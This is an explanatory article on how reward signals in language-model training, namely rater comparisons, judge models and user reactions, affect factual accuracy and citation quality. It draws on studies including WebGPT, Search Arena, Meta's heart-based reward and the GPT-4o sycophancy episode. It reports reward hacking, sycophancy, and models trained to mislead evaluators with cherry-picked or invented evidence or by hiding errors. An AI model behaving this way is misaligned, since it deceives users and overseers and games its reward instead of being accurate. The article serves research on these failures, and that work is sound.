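# Reward signals for factual accuracy and citation quality in language model training

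## How a reward changes what a model asserts and cites

Many of the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now retrieve web pages or documents before they answer, and attach citations to what they write. Developers shape these answers partly by reward. They let the model write answers, score each one, and adjust the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from a person who compares two answers, a user who presses a thumbs-up button, or software that checks claims against documents. The choice of score matters because the model gets better at whatever raises it, which is only sometimes accuracy. The choice may also affect how much evidence a model requires before it asserts something about a medicine, say, rather than a film.

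### From predicting text to earning a reward

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of web text. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

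Both models got the name right. Pretraining had supplied the fact, and later training changed what each model did with it. Lambert describes light post-training (post-training is everything after pretraining) as drawing out what the model has already learned, though he expects this description to fit less well as developers spend more computing power on post-training. This implies a practical limit for factual questions, because a reward can't favour a correct answer that the model never produces.

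In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers write or collect good answers to many prompts, and the model learns to imitate them with the same next-token objective. The training counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to respond to questions rather than to write them. Because the examples are all good answers, they don't show the model which answers to avoid.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using rewards for its own answers. Given the prompt "Does vitamin C prevent colds?", the model, called the policy in this setting, writes several answers. They differ because it picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. One answer might be no, with a link to a review of clinical trials; another might be yes, with a link to a shop that sells supplements; a third might hedge and cite nothing. Each answer then gets a reward, which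 can come from a reward model (a model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer), an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output), or a verifier (any procedure that checks an answer against a reference, a document or a search result). The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely, then moves on to the next prompt.

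This training has grown in scale. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe became standard, went through this loop on 31,000 prompts. Lambert describes some recent recipes as training a set of specialist models by reinforcement learning, then merging their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists.

The reward usually applies to the whole answer. If an answer scores well because it is clear and friendly, training makes everything in it more likely, including a wrong date or a link to an irrelevant page. Over many samples, this effect partly averages out because the wrong date also appears in low-scoring answers. But this happens only if the wrong date lowers the score, which depends on whether the grader noticed it.

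### How comparisons become a number

For most open-ended prompts no rule can compute a score, so developers collect preference data: records of which of two answers a person or a model judged better. They use these records to train a reward model, commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between comparisons and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

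$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. It does this by minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs.

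The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so no particular score means "accurate". A rater comparing two false answers still picks one, and the reward model trains on that choice as it would on any other.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, updates a model by comparing the scores of several answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers to the vitamin C question score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The algorithm raises the probability of the answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the two with negative advantages, with a cap on how far a single update can push. The original method also divides these advantages by the spread of the scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov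 and colleagues (2026) used a variant without this division to train a model at Meta to write more accurate long answers. In either version, if the reward gives the same score to two answers that differ only in whether the cited page supports the claim, both get the same advantage and the model learns nothing about citation support from that pair.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Its loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, each measured relative to the starting model, and falls as that gap widens in favour of the preferred answer. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall in practice, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may go to answers that appear in neither half of the pair. A developer who pairs well-sourced answers with badly sourced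 ones can therefore see the loss improve without the model producing well-sourced answers more often.

Most implementations also penalise drift from the starting model. In the usual notation the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model thought improbable. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to home. The penalty helps against garbled text and other wreckage from chasing the reward too hard, but it measures only distance. It restrains a move towards better sourcing just as much as a move towards worse.

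### Four properties of a cited claim

People often speak of a "well-sourced" or "factual" answer as if that were one quality. At least four are involved: whether the claim is true, whether the cited page supports it (citation support), whether that kind of source is credible enough for that kind of question (source suitability), and whether the stated confidence matches the evidence. Here is an invented answer to the vitamin C question, with invented sources:

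> Taking vitamin C every day does not stop most people from catching colds (source: a thread on a runners' forum). It does make colds slightly shorter (source: a health ministry's page on vitamin C). Starting it once a cold has begun makes no difference (source: a review of clinical trials).

Suppose that good trials support the claims about prevention and about shorter colds, that the ministry's page lists only recommended daily amounts, and that the review found mixed results in a few small trials of starting late.

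The claim about prevention is then true, and the forum thread does contain it, but a thread by strangers is a poor source on a medical question. The claim about shorter colds is also true, and a health ministry is a respectable source, but the linked page doesn't mention colds, so the citation fails. The source for the claim about starting late is suitable and covers the subject, but "no difference at all" is much stronger than mixed results from a few small trials can support. A reader can tell that this claim is overconfident without knowing whether it is true.

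A false claim can also have perfect citation support if the cited page contains the same mistake.

Source suitability is the least familiar of the four. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-augmented models, measures it separately, using a grid that scores six types of source from 1 to 5 in each of ten subject areas. In medicine and law, wikis, forums, blogs and social media score 1, and only official and research sources score 5. For shopping, travel and everyday questions, no type of source scores below 3. The study counts a citation as a failure at 2 or below, so the runners' forum fails as a source on vitamin C but would pass as a source on which running shoes to buy. These scores are judgements about which sources suit which questions, and other people might score them differently. But the grid makes a standard that changes with the question definite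 enough to compute, and therefore to use as a reward.

### Proxies, and what the giver of a signal could see

Every available score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what developers want. Proxies work up to a point. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. At first the policy's scores rose on both reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the one used for training stopped carrying over to the other. Unlike ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its examples, here the model does get better at the proxy, but the proxy never quite matched the goal. The extreme case is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

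Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded factual precision, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports. Their models drifted towards short answers, because an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty and is much easier to write. Rewarding the amount of correct detail as well let models score highly by adding irrelevant facts. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail. An answer can also have all four properties and still not answer the question.

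Human approval is open to the same problem. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs held out from fitting, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that were truthful and answers that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful,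 and the data are several years old. Still, a reward model trained on such choices will reward agreement as well as truth.

Raters reward some false answers partly because of taste, but a more basic reason is that they often cannot see what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. The paper assumes an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever looks better under that belief. Reinforcement learning from such feedback then maximises how good the model's behaviour looks to the evaluator. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator takes the absence of error messages to mean success, the assistant gets a higher reward for hiding errors than for reporting them.

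Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training settles on a policy worse than the best one, that policy must make its results look better than they are, spend effort on making a good impression at the cost of real performance, or both. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help. Training that correctly accounts for what the evaluator was able to see could help. Small experiments by the same researchers support this, but they had to assume that the evaluator's beliefs were known.

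Their example from a real product is ChatGPT with web access, where users press thumbs up or down without having seen the pages that the model read. Someone who reads the invented answer about vitamin C sees a claim and the name of a health ministry. Unless they open the link, they can't tell whether the page supports the claim or only lists daily amounts, so they will give the same rating either way. The first question about any signal is therefore what the person or system giving it could see at the time. The table below answers that question for the basic form of each signal that developers can use.

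| Signal | Who or what supplies it | Claim is true | Cited page supports it | Source suits the question | Confidence matches the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater comparison | A person (often paid) who chooses between two answers | As far as the rater knows or looks it up | Only if the rater opens the page | Partly, from the source's name | Tone only, unless the rater checks the evidence |
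| User rating | A user who presses thumbs up or down | Only where the user already knows or finds out | Only if the user opens the page | Partly, from the source's name | Tone only |
| Click | A log of what the user opened | No | No | No | No |
| Claim check | Software that compares each claim with evidence it retrieves | Yes, as far as the evidence is right and complete | No, unless the evidence is the cited page | No | No, unless it also grades the wording |
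| Citation check | A person or LLM judge who reads the claim beside the cited page | No, since the page may be wrong | Yes | No | Partly: it can catch a claim stronger than its page |
| Source check | A grid or judge that scores the type of source for the type of question | No | No | Yes, by type rather than page by page | No |

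## What raters and judge models reward in answers with citations

Developers began training models on comparisons of cited answers in late 2021. The two earliest systems, WebGPT and GopherCite, showed raters the evidence directly so that they didn't have to open a link to see it.

### The first systems trained on such comparisons

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser, copied passages, and wrote an answer citing them as numbered references. For the *WebGPT* paper, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, most of them to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Raters saw the quoted passages with each answer and judged, among other things, how well the passages supported the claims. They didn't have to research the subject themselves, which would have been slow and more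 subjective.

The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it separately for reinforcement learning and for best-of-64 sampling, in which the model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one to show. In comparisons with a model that only imitated human browsing, raters preferred the reinforcement-learning version 58% of the time and the best-of-64 version 68% of the time. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the people who had demonstrated the task in 56% of comparisons, and to the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations and hired new raters, so the citations can't explain that result.

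Nakano and colleagues also warned that a capable enough model trained on this reward would learn to pick sources that raters find convincing, even where those sources misrepresent the wider evidence, because raters judged only the passages that the model had chosen to quote. They reported early signs of this in WebGPT.

DeepMind gave raters a narrower job when it trained GopherCite. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, answer questions and support each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Raters said whether the answer was a plausible reply, whether the quote supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. DeepMind trained a reward model on the preferences and used it for reinforcement learning and for choosing among sampled answers. Raters judged the answers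 plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of a set from Explain Like I'm Five.

An answer can meet both conditions and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's marketing. A rater who followed the instructions could mark that answer as supported. Menick and colleagues presented citation as only one part of making a model trustworthy.

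### What visitors to Search Arena vote for

The largest public record of people's preferences among answers with citations comes from Search Arena, a website where visitors ask their own questions and see answers from two anonymous search-augmented models side by side. The answers include clickable citations, and visitors can vote for one answer, a tie, or neither. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in the spring of 2025, by users in 136 countries. Only 19.3% of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or help with a task.

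To find out what goes with winning, the researchers added terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference between the two answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and $\gamma$ is the coefficient on $z$, estimated from the data. The method comes from *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, Search Arena's parent site. LMSYS used it to separate the effects of length and formatting from everything else that makes an answer win.

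To compute $z$, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers' citation counts by their sum, so 8 citations against 4 gives 4/12, or 0.33, while 20 against 16 gives 0.11. It then applies a step described in the post only as "normalize". If this means dividing by the standard deviation, as is common, then $z = 1$ is a difference of ordinary size. If the step leaves the ratio unchanged, $z = 1$ occurs only when one answer has all the citations and the other has none. The table gives the chance of winning at $z = 1$ for an otherwise evenly matched answer.

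| Feature of the answer | Coefficient | Chance of winning at $z = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| More citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| More citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| More citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Cites technology and coding sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Cites forums and blogs | 0.061 | 51.5% |
| Cites social media | 0.057 | 51.4% |
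| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

On the more cautious reading of "normalize", having 8 supporting citations against a competing answer's 4 would raise an answer's chance of winning to only about 52.4%. The effect is modest on either reading, but training on thousands of comparisons can still pick it up.

The rows on supporting and irrelevant citations matter most for training. To get them, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, 100 from each type of request, and downloaded the cited pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into pairs of a claim and its citation, and labelled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. People checked a subset of the labels. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equal, and citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect. A reward model trained only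 on such votes would get little signal to score a claim with a supporting citation above one with an irrelevant citation, and irrelevant citations are easier to produce.

That result is weaker than it looks, for several reasons. The study is correlational, as the researchers stress. They did not replace good citations with bad ones in the same answer and measure how the votes changed. A long answer also tends to contain more claims, so it will usually have more supporting and more irrelevant citations than a short one, and the researchers describe no control for length in this step. If voters like longer answers, that preference could explain part of the association between votes and both counts. Contradictions may also be too rare in 800 conversations for an effect to show. Finally, the researchers found that the irrelevant citations included invented connections, loosely related pages,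 and claims that differed slightly from what the page said. A voter who opened a page of that last kind might well have been satisfied.

Length does not fully explain the preference for citations, though. In an earlier analysis of 7,000 votes, Arena, the organisation behind the site, tested length, number of citations and types of source together. Length and number of citations stayed significant, but types of source did not.

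The findings on source types are fragile, and the categories are rough. Any address containing the word "blog" counts as a community source, whether a hobbyist or a research institute wrote it. After reading rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the result on Wikipedia arose because its articles are long and broad, and because they are poorly suited to questions about current events. In one case, a voter asking about sports news sensibly preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages to one that cited Wikipedia. Technology comparisons, market analysis and entertainment made up much of the traffic, and a forum post is often a decent source on such subjects. Because the analysis pools all topics, it can't show whether the same voters would accept a forum post as a source on a drug interaction.

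Votes on Search Arena separated the models sharply, even though the models were about equally accurate on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with known answers. The researchers ran the models on 500 SimpleQA questions, and all of them scored between 89% and 93%. GPT-4o mini with search got 91.2% right and won 29.3% of its comparisons on Search Arena, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 90.6% right and won 66.7%. Part of the gap in win rates must come from the harder requests that SimpleQA doesn't cover, but the gap was just as wide when the researchers kept only the requests for facts and for summaries of facts.

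But the content of an answer has some effect on votes even when voters can't see citations. In another experiment, the researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary chat arena both with and without search, and hid the search version's citations. Across 544 comparisons, neither version had a significant lead overall, but voters significantly preferred the search version on factual questions.

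### Researchers who prefer fewer citations

A study from this year points the other way. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, where 102 researchers chose between answers to questions about the scientific literature. Two measures of citation matter here. Citation count is the number of citations in an answer. Citation diversity is the Shannon entropy of the sources:

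$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2 bits. One that cites the same four papers twice each also has a diversity of 2 bits, with double the count. One that cites eight papers once each has 3 bits.

When one answer's lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points. When its lead in citation count grew by the same amount, its chance fell by about 3.5 points. The effect of diversity only just reached significance, but the effect of count was clear. Hou and colleagues found larger effects in the same directions in a second dataset, ResearchQA, with +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for count. This study is also correlational, and the ResearchQA figures are much less certain because they come from only 169 usable comparisons,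 made by annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them.

Visitors to Search Arena preferred answers with more citations, while the researchers who voted on SciArena preferred answers with fewer. Both groups could open the cited sources, so access doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have opened the sources more often or understood them better, but neither study measured this.

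Length doesn't settle the question either. Hou and colleagues controlled for length and for how much content was unique to each answer. Arena also controlled for length, and its raters still preferred answers with citations.

Expertise is a more plausible explanation. A researcher may recognise padding in a list of references, and may find a sentence with five names in brackets harder to read. But the groups also answered different questions in different formats, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from those differences. Two results count against expertise as a full explanation. In Search Arena, the preference for more citations was strongest for requests for analysis, which are about the closest the site has to literature questions. And the expert annotators in ResearchQA strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points for each standard deviation, so expertise does not remove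 preferences for surface features in general. Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 of their comparisons again. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original users 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Much of the conflict may come from what each study held constant. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of citation count with diversity fixed, and the simplest way to add citations without adding diversity is to cite the same papers again. Miroyan and colleagues had no separate term for diversity, so their estimate for count also includes any benefit of drawing on more sources. If people like a wider range of sources but dislike repetition, both studies would come out roughly as they did. This doesn't fully explain the SciArena figures, however. If an extra source raised diversity and count by one standard deviation each, the net effect would still be slightly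 negative in SciArena, while in ResearchQA it would be positive. An experiment that varied the number of sources and repetitions separately would settle more than further analysis of old votes.

A reward model trained on Search Arena's votes would push a policy towards adding links, and one trained on SciArena's would push it towards citing a range of papers sparingly, even though the developer hadn't asked for either behaviour.

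### Judge models that cannot open the source

Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers often have an LLM judge compare answers instead. Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four such judges: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork Critic 70B. Only Skywork had been trained specifically to compare answers. The researchers prompted the judges to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations, but the judges had no access to the cited papers. The researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders to control for any preference for the answer that came first.

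The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead on each feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Content the other answer lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
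| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

All four judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also favoured longer answers, which the researchers did not. Skywork did not favour longer answers, but it penalised extra citations more than three times as heavily as people did. Training with Llama in place of the researchers would therefore produce a wordier model, and training with Skywork might produce one that cites too little. A single figure for how often each judge agrees with people would not show these differences.

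Adding an instruction not to let length influence the decision left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more verdicts, but at least 84% stayed the same.

ResearchQA's answers use numbered citations with a list of references at the end. Sometimes a number has no matching entry, or an entry is never cited in the text, and readers can see this without opening a source. Human annotators penalised these mismatches by about 10 points per standard deviation, but none of the four judge models penalised them significantly.

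Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists without changing the text of the answers. In separate tests, they changed every publication year to a future one, changed every year to a wrong past one, scrambled the words in each title, or swapped the web addresses so that each title linked to a different paper. Each of the first three changes made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to pick the altered answer. Swapping the addresses reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

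The swapped addresses do the most harm to a reader who clicks, because every link leads to the wrong paper. The judges could not follow the links, so they had little evidence of the swap. Every judge penalised wrong dates in the past more than dates in the future, even though future dates are obviously impossible. Perhaps some judges had memorised the real dates, or penalised references that looked old. Either way, the judges reacted to how a reference list looks, which is a poor guide to whether its references are right. A judge that can read the cited page might catch the swap, though it also makes errors.

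Earlier work had shown that looking authoritative can help a bad answer too. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) added fake references to one answer in a pair and counted how often judges switched to it. They also tested the effects of planting factual errors and improving the formatting. Human and model judges were both vulnerable, to varying degrees, and even the best judges of the time had considerable biases. Fake references probably work best when they make an answer look researched and its rival does not. In SciArena, both answers already had citations, which may be why adding more had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen and counted against an answer with Llama and Skywork.

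Raters and judge models can also penalize clear factual errors less than poor presentation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### When the wrong answer is the convincing one

These biases would matter less if wrong answers were reliably less persuasive than right ones. Sharma and colleagues, who found in preference data that raters favour answers that match a user's beliefs, also tested this directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment, and compared answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected the mistake.

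The preference model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred an answer that agreed with a user's misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It chose the correction much more often when the correction also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose between an agreeing answer and an explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They couldn't always tell which answer was true, and flattery can't explain their errors because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

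Sharma and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. Each agreeing answer was the one that another preference model scored as most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts, so it was more polished than an ordinary wrong answer. But training also selects for answers that score well. In a further experiment, the researchers prompted a model to agree with users and used the Claude 2 preference model to select the best of up to 4,096 of its answers. This reduced agreement with false beliefs overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers still agreed with the mistake, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always preferred the truth made the selection. The sampled answers therefore often included a truthful one that the preference model did not select.

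The effects of full training were more mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's errors. It already did both before that stage, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause. The researchers conclude that human preferences contribute to the problem.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs as correct by 24.1% on the questions about passages and by 18.3% on the programming problems. On the questions about passages, the trained models defended wrong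 answers with evidence they had cherry-picked from the passage or made up.

This is close to what Nakano and colleagues had warned of, and it happened without anyone training the models to deceive. If the time limit had been an hour, people might have caught many of the errors. But raters who produce training data at scale rarely have an hour for each answer, and neither do most users.

Many annotation projects let raters, especially experts, set their own standards, and even experts take shortcuts when they judge citations. To collect better comparisons, Hou and colleagues recommend written criteria for citation quality and tools that show raters the relevant passage from each source. They also suggest giving LLM judges access to the cited documents, and choosing a judge by the biases developers can accept rather than by its overall agreement with people. They didn't test whether these changes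 improve the trained models, and written criteria would have to settle questions on which people disagree, such as which sentences need a citation.

For WebGPT, OpenAI showed raters the relevant passage. This makes citation support much easier to judge, but raters still see only the evidence that the model cited. To catch cherry-picking, someone has to look for sources that the answer left out.

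## Ratings and reactions from users of deployed chatbots

Paid raters work from instructions, and some see the passage behind a citation. Chatbot users get no instructions and rarely rate anything, but there are a great many of them, they ask about things that matter to them, and their reactions cost the developer almost nothing. Meta and OpenAI have both trained models on such reactions. In describing this training, neither company reported whether answers became more accurate, and OpenAI withdrew one of the resulting models within days.

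### How a tap becomes a reward

The most detailed account comes from Meta, whose chatbot, Meta AI, lets users press and hold on a reply to attach a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward.

Each example drawn from the logs consisted of a reply, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, so a 0 carries very little information. The reply may have annoyed the user, delighted a user who never leaves hearts, or contained an error nobody noticed.

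The hearts also clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing. People often used them to end a conversation on a warm note. Someone who has just checked the dose of a medicine has less reason to leave a heart, even if the answer was good.

From these logs the researchers trained a reward model that predicts the probability of a heart, $\hat p$. They started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and used a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the predictor had enough of them to learn from. For each example, training reduces the loss

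$$-\left[y\log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\right]$$

where $y$ is the label. If a reply did get a heart, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3.

A rater who compares two answers judges them on the same question, but a user's heart applies to a single reply with no alternative to compare. A model trained to predict hearts may therefore partly learn which conversations attract them rather than which replies deserve them. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic and randomly discarded one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining single answers ranked new pairs only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. This result is encouraging, but raters had carefully judged every answer in that test, while 999 in 1,000 of Meta's logged replies had received no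 such judgement.

Some chatbots avoid the problem by occasionally showing a user two replies to the same message and asking which is better. Developers can fit the Bradley-Terry model directly to those choices.

Meta combined the heart predictor with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on comparisons by paid annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt in the hearts set, the model wrote four replies, and Meta trained it on the one the heart predictor scored highest. The helpfulness and safety rewards did not score those four replies, though training on their own prompts could still restrain the model's general habits.

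### Meta's live test

Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These correlations concern return visits rather than the quality of answers.

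The researchers then gave the three versions to randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

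The relative gains are large, but the absolute gains are tiny. Out of 10,000 replies, about 10 got a heart without the new reward, 11 with the smaller weight and 13 with the larger. The reported losses of helpfulness are 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale where only differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores are still on the Bradley-Terry scale, the drop of 0.25 means that an average reply from the version without the new reward would win about 56% of comparisons against one from the version with the larger weight.

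The rise in "bye" is a clear case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people leave hearts when they say goodbye. The model therefore learned to say goodbye before the user did. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the larger weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. If messages in the training data contained "bye" about as often as the baseline's did, only about 1.4% of hearts went to such messages. Even this weak association was enough to make the word almost four times as common.

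The study did not measure factual accuracy before and after training, and the closest evidence is in its appendix. When the researchers read replies with hearts, they found some factual answers that users apparently believed. But the trained predictor was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since few people leave a heart for a refusal. An honest "I don't know" would presumably score low for the same reason, though they didn't test that.

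Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness and safety. That seems right, because their evidence indicates that rewarding a model for heart reactions does almost nothing to encourage accuracy on facts such as dates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after it became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

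OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

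An invented example shows how adding user ratings to the reward can favor flattery. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. The ranking changes when the thumbs reward exceeds a third of the total, so a modest change in weights can reverse what the model learns about a whole class of questions. OpenAI has not published its weights.

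OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they will do the same in an A/B test, so these tests had little chance of revealing the sycophancy.

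Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) also cover the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy, but OpenAI's post-mortem maintains that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, people who read the answers were uneasy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

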